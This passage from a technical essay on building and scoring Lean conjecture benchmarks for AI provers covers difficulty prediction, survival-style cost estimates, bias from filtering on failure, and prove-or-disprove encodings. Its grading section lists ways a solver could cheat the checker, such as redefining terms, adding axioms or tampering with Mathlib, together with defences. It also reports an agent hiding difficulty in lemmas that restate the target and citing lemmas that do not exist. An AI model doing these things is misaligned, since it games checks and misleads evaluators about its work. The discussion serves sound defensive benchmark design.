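Only the strongest prover did worse with each added state. Its drop from 68% to 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 37 percentage points, so it could be chance. Overall, one-state machines were easier than the rest, but adding states beyond two made no difference, even though the number of possible machines rose from 20,736 with two states to over 4 billion with four. The number of states limits how complicated a machine can be, but a four-state machine can still halt on its first step. A parameter closer to the proof, such as the number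 of steps before halting, might predict difficulty better.

The second family consists of equations that mix arithmetic with bitwise logic. With a library of helper lemmas, the best prover proved 12 of 100 linear equations. Without it, the same prover proved none of them and none of 40 non-linear equations, so these scores don't show whether the linear or non-linear equations are harder. Before extending a trend to larger parameters, a builder needs a range of parameters over which provers sometimes succeed and their pass rates fall steadily as the parameters grow.

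Settings that are only instructions to a language model are less reliable still. Tian and colleagues prompted a model to make theorems harder. One of their published examples starts from the fact that 133 divides 11ⁿ⁺² + 12²ⁿ⁺¹ for every n. The "harder" version says that 133 divides the greatest common divisor of two consecutive values. It follows from the original in one line:

```lean
example (a : ℕ → ℕ) (h : ∀ n, 133 ∣ a n) (n : ℕ) :
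    133 ∣ Nat.gcd (a n) (a (n + 1)) :=
  Nat.dvd_gcd (h n) (h (n + 1))
```

### Subgoals closed and special cases proved

Zhang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the share of subgoals a failed attempt closes is a poor measure of how near the proof is. They split the proofs of ten equations into 356 single steps and had models choose the right lemma for each. o4-mini got 352 right (98.9%). If errors were independent, a model this accurate would complete a 36-step proof about two-thirds of the time, but o4-mini proved only 2 of 100 whole equations with the same lemmas. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B got only 258 steps right but proved 12 equations, so the step scores ranked the two models in the wrong order.

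One reason is that the steps came from finished proofs, so each task supplied the next expression to aim for, which nobody has for an unresolved conjecture. The number of subgoals also depends on how a prover divides the problem. It can split a conjecture into ten parts, close nine, and leave all the difficulty in the tenth.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its own success on open conjectures posed by people. It estimated an 85% chance of solving a conjecture about a curved surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It then reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of explicit expressions, and Lean checked the reduction. Neither the model nor anyone in the study proved the conditions, so the conjecture stayed open.

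*VERITAS* (2026) prompts a model for the probability that a partial Lean proof can be completed. The prompt specifies 0 if the remaining goal is false and a low value if it is no simpler than the original theorem. This probability is the right thing to estimate, but the estimate is again a model's judgement. Such estimates are more useful for choosing which branch of a proof search to continue, which is also the purpose of the progress predictor in *LeanProgress* (2025).

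Special cases can also mislead because a false statement can have many true ones, as with the earlier claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Weaker versions of a conjecture can mislead in the same way. Erdős conjectured that if all subsets of a set of n positive integers have different sums, the largest integer is at least c · 2ⁿ for some constant c > 0. He and Leo Moser proved the slightly weaker bound c · 2ⁿ/√n, which looks close to a proof of the conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has disproved the conjecture.

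A builder can still log subgoals and special cases and test whether they predict difficulty. Special cases can also be useful as separate items with their own pass rates.

### Costs that exceed the budget

An unresolved item is known to cost more to resolve than the amount spent on it so far. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) describes censoring as the defining feature of survival analysis, the statistical study of how long an event takes to happen. Here the event is a checked proof or disproof, and the quantity measured is money instead of time.

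Suppose an agent works on five items. It resolves three, and the builder stops the other two at different limits. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates what share of items would remain unresolved after each amount of spending:

| Item | Outcome | Spent | Items not yet resolved or stopped | Estimated share unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Resolved | $20 | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | Resolved | $60 | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
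| C | Stopped | $100 | 3 | 60% |
| D | Resolved | $150 | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| E | Stopped | $300 | 1 | 30% |

Each time an item is resolved, the estimate falls by that item's share of the remaining items. Stopping item C doesn't lower the estimate, but it leaves fewer items, so each later resolution lowers the estimate by a larger share. The estimated median cost is $150, where the estimated share of unresolved items first falls below half. Averaging only the resolved items would give $77, and counting the two limits as costs would give $126, both of which underestimate the average cost.

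The method assumes that C was no harder than the other items still unresolved at $100. If the builder stopped work on C because it looked hopeless, the estimates for higher spending are too optimistic. The builder should therefore set spending limits in advance.

Extending the curve beyond the largest budget is much riskier. The simplest model assumes a constant rate of success per dollar. The agent resolved three items for $630, or one per $210, so the model predicts that it would resolve 99% of such items within $1,000 each. But if E is independent of Lean's axioms, or beyond this agent's ability, the share resolved can never exceed 80%.

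Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who never relapse, and they use "cure models", which include a share of cases in which the event never happens. That share is hard to estimate. Consider two pools in which 60% of the items cost $100 on average to resolve. In the first pool the other 40% are impossible, and in the second they cost $10,000 on average. If each group is resolved at a constant rate per dollar, 43% of the first pool and 42% of the second would remain unresolved after spending $300 per item, which is too close for any analysis of that run to tell the pools apart reliably. After $10,000 per item, 40% of the first pool and 15% of the second would remain.

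Adamczewski and Bloom report results for 68 expert-selected Erdős problems. With a limit of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at an average cost of about $10,000 per resolution. If every problem had that expected cost, spending $220,000 evenly across the set would resolve about 19. Actual spending exceeded $220,000, though it was not spread evenly, and the model resolved five. It resolved one of them in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. The $10,000 average is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of resolving any of these problems.

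The Kaplan–Meier curve also gives the same forecast for all items that have failed at the same budget. To rank them, a builder can fit a regression to both resolved and censored items, in which the predictors discussed above raise or lower the rate of success. If models solve items at a constant rate, FVSpec's success rates of 70% on "easy" items and 49% on "hard" ones would mean that models solve the easy items about 1.8 times as fast. This difference is small when the budget needed to solve an item varies by factors of ten or more.

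### Checking predictions against later results

A builder can test these predictions by recording them now and waiting for stronger provers.

1. Freeze the exact Lean statements. For each item, record the probability that a system with a stated budget will resolve it by a stated date.
2. Publish the forecasts, or a cryptographic hash of them, before anyone makes new attempts.
3. Run each new prover on every item with the same budget, whatever the forecast.
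4. Check the ranking with AUROC. For predicted costs, count how often the predictions put a pair of items in the right order, using only pairs whose order is known. In the five-item example this excludes C and D, because C might have cost more or less than $150, and also C and E.
5. Check calibration by comparing forecasts with outcomes in bands. Items with forecasts near 20% should resolve about 20% of the time.
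6. Compare the results with a simple alternative, such as ranking by statement length.

Khaitan and colleagues carried out much of this procedure. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of resolving each one at 50% or higher. It worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that were already resolved, three that did not pose a clear true-or-false question, and two for which the model had solved only a misstated version. Those two solutions would have counted if the statements had been machine-invented. The model resolved 9 of the remaining 87.

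| Forecast | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were badly calibrated, averaging 62% against a success rate of 10%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored. The AUROC of 0.714 suggests that the forecasts were more useful for ranking conjectures, but the ranking may be no better than chance. Some conjectures were closely related, and an analysis that allows for this, on a slightly larger set of 92, gives a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. With 300 independent conjectures, 30 of them resolved, the interval around an AUROC of 0.7 would be about ±0.11.

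The study also lacks the equal budgets described in step 3. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how much effort the model put into each conjecture. If it put more into those it rated as promising, its forecasts were partly self-fulfilling.

Resolved items don't represent the unresolved pool, because they are easier for the provers that tried them and may have received more attention. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems that papers report resolving with AI. Of these, 14 are explicitly Erdős-related, probably partly because the website that collects Erdős problems is well known. Neglected problems can also be easy, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against confusing obscurity with difficulty. Eight of the nine conjectures that ChatGPT resolved came from the half of its list that it had classed as lesser-known.

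This selection can make good predictions look bad. Suppose a predictor correctly gives a group of items a median cost of $1,000, and a new prover gets $300 for each. Every item the prover resolves will cost at most $300, so checking only those items would suggest that the predictor overestimates costs more than threefold. The builder should score the forecasts for all the items, counting each unresolved one as costing more than $300. This removes the bias for costs up to $300, but a predictor that separates $50 items from $300 items may still be useless for separating $3,000 items from impossible ones.

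## Correcting the bias from keeping only items that provers fail

One way to build a hard test set is to run a strong prover on every candidate and keep only the statements it fails to prove. Scores on such a set will be low, but not only because the statements are difficult. The filter also keeps statements that are unprovable, statements the prover missed by chance, and statements that exploit a weakness of that particular prover. Each of these needs its own correction.

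### Unprovable items always survive

As shown earlier, unprovable items make up a larger share of a prover's failures than of the full set. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are unprovable and that the task accepts only proofs.

| Share of sound statements the filtering prover proves | Sound statements left | Unprovable share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 10% |
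| 90% | 95 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 on average | 84% |

A stronger filtering prover therefore leaves a worse set unless the builder removes the defects another way. In the third row, even a perfect prover could score only 66%. The same effect explains why 13 of the 20 unproved statements in Dong and Ma's audit were unprovable, a higher share than in the collection they came from.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by human experts, has a similar problem with its answer key. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed to answer it. A question with a wrong official answer passes this check easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Reviewers then missed many of these errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam,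 cites an analysis by the research organization FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

Lean conjectures have no answer key, so the closest equivalent to a wrong key is an unprovable statement. The builder can deal with most of these by letting both the filtering prover and the provers being tested submit disproofs. Only statements independent of Lean's axioms are then sure to survive every filter.

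### Bad luck looks like difficulty

A prover with a true pass rate of 10% on a statement fails all 16 attempts with probability 0.9¹⁶ = 0.185. For a pass rate of 2%, the probability is 0.72. Suppose a pool has 500 statements of each kind, and the builder keeps those that the prover fails on all 16 attempts. The same prover then makes 16 new attempts at each kept statement.

| True pass rate | Statements | Kept after 16 failures | Proved in 16 fresh attempts |
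|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 93 | 75 |
| 2% | 500 | 362 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 455 | 175 |

The prover scored 0% on these 455 statements during screening and about 39% on the second run, although it had not changed. This is regression to the mean, in which items selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time. Anyone who used the screening run as the baseline would report a false improvement of about 39 points.

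The share of failures due to luck varies with the task and the kind of error. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) gave an AI agent real bugs in Python programs, and 181 of its first attempts failed. A plain retry succeeded in 29.8% of those cases. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, compared three runs of each task. When a model made a data-science error on a task, the error occurred in all three runs 51.9% of the time, compared with only 8.3% for tool and code-execution errors. These rates do not carry over to Lean, but the difference between kinds of error probably does. A run that crashes or runs out of memory is weaker evidence of difficulty than a completed attempt with a wrong proof, so the builder should repeat such runs before counting them as failures.

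Keeping an item after a single failure selects even less for difficulty. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that are easy for people but that leading models sometimes get wrong. They tried each starting question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that every model answers correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of passing this filter. They then built families of four related questions from the starting ones. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the final 544 questions correctly on a single try. Luck in the screening may explain much of this high accuracy, though the new variants and any improvement in the models could also have contributed.

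The rule suited their purpose of measuring reliability. On average, the same five models answered all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries for only 86% of the families. Someone who used the same rule to find hard Lean theorems would get a set in which strong provers can prove almost every theorem.

The screening for Humanity's Last Exam was much stricter, so early scores were low, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Some of that randomness comes from lucky guesses, which matter much less in Lean because a guess has to be a complete proof. If a prover succeeds on a fresh Lean attempt, that shows it can prove the item.

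### The filtering prover's disadvantage

Fresh attempts correct for bad luck, but they don't make the test fair to the prover that did the filtering. Suppose prover A has a pass rate of 0.9 on half of 1,000 items and 0.1 on the other half. The builder keeps the items that A fails in one attempt each. On average, the kept set has 50 items from the easier half and 450 from the harder half. Fresh attempts by A succeed on an average of 45 items from each half, or 90 of 500.

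Prover B has the same pass rates as A on every item. Prover C is just as good overall, but its strengths are unrelated to A's, so half of the kept items are easy for it.

| Prover | All 1,000 items | Kept items, screening run | Kept items, fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 18% |
| B, same strengths | 50% | Not used | 18% |
| C, unrelated strengths | 50% | Not used | 50% |

Bad luck in the screening accounts for the gap between 0% and 18%. The rest of the gap, from 18% to 50%, is the penalty for resembling the filter, and no number of fresh attempts will remove it. This penalty can reverse a ranking. A weaker prover D that solves 30% of the pool, with strengths unrelated to A's, also solves 30% of the kept set, beating A by 12 points.

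The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. Let *a* and *x* be the pass rates of A and another prover X on the same item. The builder keeps the item with probability 1 − *a*, so X's expected score on the kept set is the average of *x*(1 − *a*) divided by the average of 1 − *a*. This equals

mean of *x* − covariance of *a* and *x* / (1 − mean of *a*)

The covariance measures the extent to which the two provers tend to solve the same items. If X's pass rates vary as much as A's do in this example, X's score is 50% minus 32 percentage points times the correlation between *a* and *x*, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 34%.

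More screening attempts make the penalty larger. If the builder keeps only items that A fails 16 times in a row, practically all of them come from the half where A's pass rate is 0.1. A's score on fresh attempts falls to 10%, while C still scores 50% because the kept items are no harder for it.

### Evidence from adversarially filtered tests

Researchers in other fields call this kind of selection adversarial filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it changes how models rank, using an algorithm called AFLite on four English-language datasets. A language model first turns each example into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then predict the answer from those numbers, and AFLite drops the examples that most of them get right. It repeats this until a round removes few examples.

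Phang and colleagues ran the procedure with each of 18 language models as the filter. Stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all the models. On one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The choice of filter also changed the models' ranking. A model that shared its pretrained base with the filter usually fell several places and never rose.

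The tested models were trained separately from the copies used for filtering, so reused results do not explain the drop. The drop corresponds to the 18% in the example above, not the 0%. ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool a given model, provides similar evidence. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored at about chance.

Noise probably explains part of the reshuffling. After filtering with strong models, all scores on two of the datasets lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking. The same would happen in a Lean set where every prover scores close to zero. If two provers solve 2% and 4% of 500 independent items, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

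The stronger filters also kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. Lean avoids such disagreements because its kernel checks the proofs, but unprovable statements build up in a similar way when only the items that provers fail are kept.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested a stronger model on a set filtered with a weaker one. The original set had 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. In some questions, the wording of the options alone gives away the answer. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed an item if the model picked the right option at least five times. This left 8,128 items. With the questions still hidden, Haiku answered 20.4% of these correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the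 filtering, answered 51.5% correctly.

The filter found a weakness that most models share. With the question hidden, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on the removed items. Models that agreed more often with Haiku's choices tended to have a larger difference in score between removed and kept items. The correlation was 0.89, but it fell to 0.58 without one model that almost always chose option A.

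Ovcharov's filter targeted a shortcut rather than difficulty. Lean proofs have no answer options to exploit, and the below-chance scores don't carry over to them. But in Lean too, we learn little about what a better model can solve by removing the items one model can solve. A Lean set may be easy for a stronger prover even if a small one can't solve any of it, and testing models similar to the filter will make the set look harder than it is.

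Comparing average scores can miss this bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares models that did not help filter its items with five model families that did. It attributes the difference in scores to the strength of the Claude and GPT families among the five, rather than to the filtering. That may be right, but the comparison cannot separate ability from bias, because a strong model could be penalized by the filtering and still score above average. The change in each model's score between an unfiltered sample and the filtered set is more informative. In the Lean example, A's score drops from 50% to 18%, while C's does not drop.

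### Correcting the scores

The builder should discard the screening results and rerun every prover on the kept items, including the prover that did the filtering. In the pool with pass rates of 10% and 2%, 16 attempts on each of the 455 kept items come to 7,280. If the builder uses the second run to remove more items, the reported scores must come from a third run. Keeping only the items that fail another 16 attempts would leave about 279, and the same prover would still prove 31% of them in 16 more attempts.

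A generator that produces families of similar items makes it easier to separate the items used for selection from those used for scoring. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test whose builders tried three development items from each family on Claude Sonnet 5. They kept a family if the model failed at least two of the three, with at least one failure by a wide margin, then built the test from newly generated items. This removes the bias from selecting individual items that the model failed by luck, but a family can still be selected by luck, and Sonnet 5 remains at a disadvantage if the chosen families match its weaknesses. The method would suit rule-based Lean generators, such as the one for Busy Beaver problems. It suits language-model generators less well because two statements from the same seed file can differ greatly in difficulty.

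If the builder filters with a prover that is not in the ranking, no ranked prover's own failures decide which items stay. However, the builder then needs an extra capable prover and cannot publish a comparable score for it. Ranked provers related to the filter are still at a disadvantage, as Phang and colleagues' results for models with a shared base suggest. The builder should therefore choose a filter trained differently from the ranked provers, or at least report which of them are related to it.

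Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filtering models, which takes more compute. The penalty to each filtering prover depends on how the builder combines them. Suppose four provers have the same spread of pass rates as A but unrelated strengths. If the builder keeps only the items that all four fail, each of them scores 18% on a fresh run, and an unrelated fifth prover scores 50%. If the builder instead picks one of the four at random for each item and keeps the item when that prover fails, each of the four scores 42%. The second rule spreads the penalty across the four, but it also lets in more items that some provers find easy.

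The builder can keep every item the provers fail and add a random share of the items they solve. Each item's probability of inclusion is then known, and weighting each result by one divided by that probability gives an unbiased estimate of the score on the whole pool.

In the example with prover A, the builder keeps all 500 items that A failed and draws 100 of the 500 that it proved. The failures have an inclusion probability of 1 and a weight of 1, while the sampled successes have an inclusion probability of 0.2 and a weight of 5. All provers then make fresh attempts.

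| Prover | Proved among 500 failures | Proved among 100 sampled successes | Weighted score on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 82 | (90 + 5 × 82) / 1,000 = 50% |
| C, unrelated strengths | 250 | 50 | (250 + 5 × 50) / 1,000 = 50% |
| D, weaker | 150 | 30 | (150 + 5 × 30) / 1,000 = 30% |

The weights restore the correct order, with A and C equal and D behind. They also return unprovable items to their original share of the pool.

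Unequal weights reduce precision. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, these 600 items are equivalent to about 333 equally weighted ones. With only 25 successes, each given a weight of 20, the 525 items would be equivalent to about 95. Drawing the sample from several levels of difficulty also helps. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compares ways to estimate an agent's score on a full set of programming tasks from a small part of it. The best method kept the original proportions of tasks that agents always, sometimes and never solve. With 5% of the tasks, it lowered the typical error from 7 to 4 percentage points in one dataset and from 11 to 7 in another.

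Weighting cannot repair a filter that discards every success, because items that A always proves have an inclusion probability of zero and nothing in the kept set represents them. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) similarly notes that when researchers remove leaked questions from a test, the remaining questions may not be representative of the original set. The builder could in principle estimate A's pass rate *a* on each item and weight the kept items by 1 / (1 − *a*), but this requires many more attempts, and the weights become huge and unreliable for items that A nearly always proves. Drawing a random sample during filtering and recording the probability and the filtering rule with each item is far easier.

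The builder should publish how many candidates entered the filter as well as how many survived. Suppose a prover has a pass rate of 25% on each of 100,000 statements. By chance, it will fail 16 times in a row on about 1,000 of them, and a builder who reported only the survivors could present them as 1,000 problems the prover cannot prove. If 1,000 statements had survived out of only 1,100, most of them would have to be harder, because only about 11 of 1,100 statements with a 25% pass rate would survive.

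Humanity's Last Exam reports that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, which reviewers reduced to about 6,000 candidates and 2,500 public questions. Publishing the size of the unfiltered pool takes almost no work, but it corrects the bias much less than a random sample does. If readers know only that C proved 250 of the 500 items kept from a pool of 1,000, C's score on the whole pool could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

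When a builder removes topics because the ranked provers all do equally well on them, then uses the same results to rank the provers, ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) handles this by splitting the permitted error rate, with 30% for removing uninformative topics and 70% for ranking the models on the rest. If the total error rate is 5%, the ranking step gets 3.5%, which makes a simple interval about 8% wider. This protects against overconfidence about the remaining topics, but it does not make them representative of the original set.

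### When filtering on failure is worth it

Filtering on failure helps by delaying saturation, the point at which the best systems all score close to 100% and a test can no longer separate them. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared, models already scored above 90% on the older test MMLU, but even GPT-5, released after the new exam, scored only 25.3% on it.

Removing easy items also saves money, though the savings are proportionally smaller than the share of items removed, because hard items cost more to test. If an agent spends $1 on each of 9,000 easy items and its full limit of $20 on each of 1,000 hard ones, testing it on the whole pool costs $29,000, and testing it on the hard items alone costs $20,000. Adding a random tenth of the easy items costs only $900 more and makes it possible to estimate the score on the whole pool.

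The filter does not harm a comparison between two provers if both would have proved every item it removed. Suppose they prove 90 and 60 of 500 kept items and all of the 500 removed ones. The difference is 30 items with or without the filter, but it is easier to see in the filtered set, where the success rates are 18% and 12%, than in the full set, where they are 59% and 56%. Removing statements that `simp` or `grind` closes is therefore much safer than removing those that a leading prover can prove, because a filter closer in ability to the ranked provers is more likely to remove items that some of them would have failed.

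| Use of the test set | Is filtering on failure suitable? |
|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses of the filtering prover | Yes, if fresh attempts confirm the failures |
| Measuring how far later provers get beyond a fixed one | Yes, with a fresh run of the fixed prover as the baseline |
| Ranking provers far stronger than the filter | Usually, after a check on the removed items |
| Ranking the filtering prover or its relatives against others | Only with a weighted sample of the removed items |
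| Estimating pass rates on a generator's whole output | Only with a weighted sample of the removed items |

For the check in the third row, the builder runs every ranked prover on a few hundred items chosen at random from those the filter removed. If each prover proves nearly all of them, the filter has barely affected the comparison. If one prover fails 10% and another 1%, the builder should add removed items to the test and weight them, because the filtered set doesn't measure part of the difference between the two provers.

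## Setting tasks that accept a proof or a disproof

In a prove-or-disprove task, a checked proof of either the statement or its negation counts as a solution. When a builder keeps only the statements that provers fail to prove, false statements accumulate. The prove-or-disprove format makes these as usable as true ones, and the builder does not need to know which statements are false.

In a prove-or-disprove task, a solver gets no credit for a verdict without a proof. A guess only decides which side the solver works on, and a wrong guess wastes time and money. If the task were a true-or-false quiz, tossing a coin would score about 50%, more than the best benchmark score in this section.

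A solver can also switch between trying to prove a statement and trying to disprove it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent in which a language model drafts Lean proofs and can pass single steps to AlphaProof. One of its targets was a question from 1996 about sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level once N is large. The agent's drafts included both "yes" and "no" as the answer, and it eventually proved that the answer is no.

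### Encoding the choice in Lean

The simplest encoding uses two separate theorems. Here they are for the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime:

```lean
def AlwaysPrime : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)

theorem target_true : AlwaysPrime := by sorry
theorem target_false : ¬ AlwaysPrime := by sorry
```

The solver completes one of the two. Here it must be the second, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41². The grader has both targets in advance, and neither changes when the solver submits a proof.

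Tsoukalas and colleagues instead used a single theorem with an editable truth value, as did the first release of *Formal Conjectures*:

```lean
theorem target : answer(sorry) ↔ AlwaysPrime := by sorry
```

*Formal Conjectures* defines the `answer( )` notation used here. The solver replaces the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and then proves the equivalence. Proving "`True` if and only if P" amounts to proving P, and proving "`False` if and only if P" amounts to disproving P.

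This encoding has a loophole if the solver can write anything in the slot. It could write `AlwaysPrime` itself and prove that the statement is equivalent to itself:

```lean
example (P : Prop) : P ↔ P := Iff.rfl
```

The grader therefore has to reject everything except the two literal values.

A variable in the wrong place causes a different problem. Suppose the generator puts `n` before the colon:

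```lean
theorem bad_scope (n : ℕ) :
    answer(sorry) ↔ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by sorry
```

With `True`, this statement means that the value is prime for every n, and with `False`, that it is prime for no n. Both are false, the second because n = 0 gives the prime 41, so neither permitted answer can be proved. This is another form of the wrong negation described in the discussion of truth sorting.

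*Formal Conjectures* had a similar fault in an early version of an Erdős problem, which asks whether any group divides exactly into several cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. The statement fixed the group before the equivalence, so "yes" meant that every group with more than one element has such a division, and "no" meant that none does. Contributors later moved the group inside a "there exists".

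The maintainers eventually replaced the editable truth value with an attribute:

```lean
@[question]
theorem target : AlwaysPrime := by sorry
```

The attribute marks the statement as a yes-or-no question. The solver proves either the theorem or its negation, and if the answer is no, the collection's entry changes to the negated statement. *Formal Conjectures* gives two reasons for replacing the editable slot with this attribute. The attribute avoids the scope problem. It also works better with external checkers such as Comparator, which compare a submission with a fixed statement, because filling in the slot changes the statement.

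The new form is logically the same as two separate theorems. For generated conjectures, I would store a named proposition, as above, and have a script produce both targets from it.

### Questions with more than two possible answers

Some questions call for a value instead of a yes or no. For example, the chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know only that it is 5, 6 or 7.

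*Formal Conjectures* states this problem as a question about the value of the number. Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures in their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, namely that the number is exactly 5, that it is exactly 6, and that it is exactly 7. Proving any one of them refutes the other two, while refuting one leaves two open.

This fits the prove-or-disprove format but gives the problem extra weight. A full answer would settle 3 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures, or 4.4 percentage points, while most problems count for 1.5. Two conjectures would be enough, one stating that the number is at least 6 and the other that it is at least 7. Both are false if the number is 5, only the first is true if it is 6, and both are true if it is 7. A partial result that rules out 5 or 7 would still settle one of them.

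A question can be split this way only if it has a short list of possible answers. For open-ended questions, *Formal Conjectures* uses a companion definition, such as `smallest_n.answer`, which the solver fills with a number before proving that the number is correct. The definition also fixes the answer's type. Without a fixed type, the solver could complete `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` with the rational number 1 or with the natural number 0, because Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 when dividing natural numbers.

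The solver can still restate the question, even when only one value is correct. If the question is "what is the smallest n with property P?", the following proof gives the answer "the smallest n with property P":

```lean
example (P : ℕ → Prop) (h : ∃ n, P n) :
    IsLeast {n | P n} (sInf {n | P n}) :=
  ⟨Nat.sInf_mem h, fun _ hn => Nat.sInf_le hn⟩
```

The solver then only has to show that some such n exists. Lean can't check whether an answer is informative, so the grader should require an explicit numeral.

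*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. A prover receives one Lean template and several candidate answers to a human-written problem, and it chooses an answer and proves it in the same attempt. The prover may propose a new answer only if every candidate is an integer or a finite decimal, and the new answer must also be an integer or a finite decimal.

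The method also detects some misformalizations. In one problem, 12 candies are shared among children who get 4 each, so there are 3 children. The Lean version required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 passed. If a problem should have one answer but two different answers have checked proofs, the translation is wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated and at least 6.1% of the statements from open-weight models. An invented question has no original to compare it with, but two accepted answers still show that it needs a tighter condition.

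### Grading submissions that may cheat

A strong solver with access to a computer may find ways to make Lean report success without proving the target, so the grader has to treat every submission as hostile. Adamczewski's benchmark OEIS Open runs the solver, the compiler and the checker in three separate containers without network access. Only the submission's Lean source leaves the solver's container.

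| Trick | Defence |
|---|---|
| Prove a similar but easier theorem | Compare the statement with a trusted copy |
| Redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial | Compare every definition the statement uses |
| Declare an axiom or leave a `sorry` | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Insert a declaration that the kernel never checked | Replay the whole submission through a fresh kernel |
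| Run malicious code during compilation | Compile in isolation from the final verdict |
| Alter Mathlib or Lean itself | Use a clean copy that the solver never touched |

SafeVerify and Comparator both check that a proof is valid and that it proves the trusted statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues used SafeVerify, as did Adamczewski. It grew out of lean4checker, a tool from Lean's developers that replays a file through the kernel to confirm that its proofs are valid. lean4checker does not check that they prove the right theorem, so SafeVerify adds the comparison with the trusted statement. Comparator comes from the organization that develops Lean, and Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems accepts only solutions that Comparator has verified.

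The rule about axioms also excludes `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler instead of the kernel. A solver can exploit this with an attribute that replaces a function's compiled code with different code. Without `native_decide`, the kernel has to check long computations itself, so the solver has to write them in a form the kernel can handle.

The choice of checker can change a score slightly. SafeVerify accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions on OEIS Open. Comparator rejected five of these, on conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two others on which SafeVerify had run out of resources. This reduced the total to 144 and the score from 30% to 29%. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions. Both tools depend on the kernel, so a bug there could let a false proof through.

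Only complete proofs should count, because partial credit would have rewarded two kinds of failure that Tsoukalas and colleagues found in the best failed drafts of AlphaProof Nexus. The agent often moved a problem's whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target, and telling it not to didn't stop it. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results but that did not exist in the literature.

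### OEIS Open

Tsoukalas and colleagues drew the 492 human conjectures in OEIS Open from 2,649 open conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. They used Google's Gemini model to select 500 that seemed interesting but not famous, had a Gemini-based agent translate them into Lean, and dropped eight for technical reasons. In August 2026 Adamczewski reported results for general-purpose models with a simple set of tools, including a command line, Lean and a computer algebra system.

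| System | Conjectures | Budget per conjecture | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | All 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | All 492 | $50 | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | All 492 | Up to about $50 per success | 9% |
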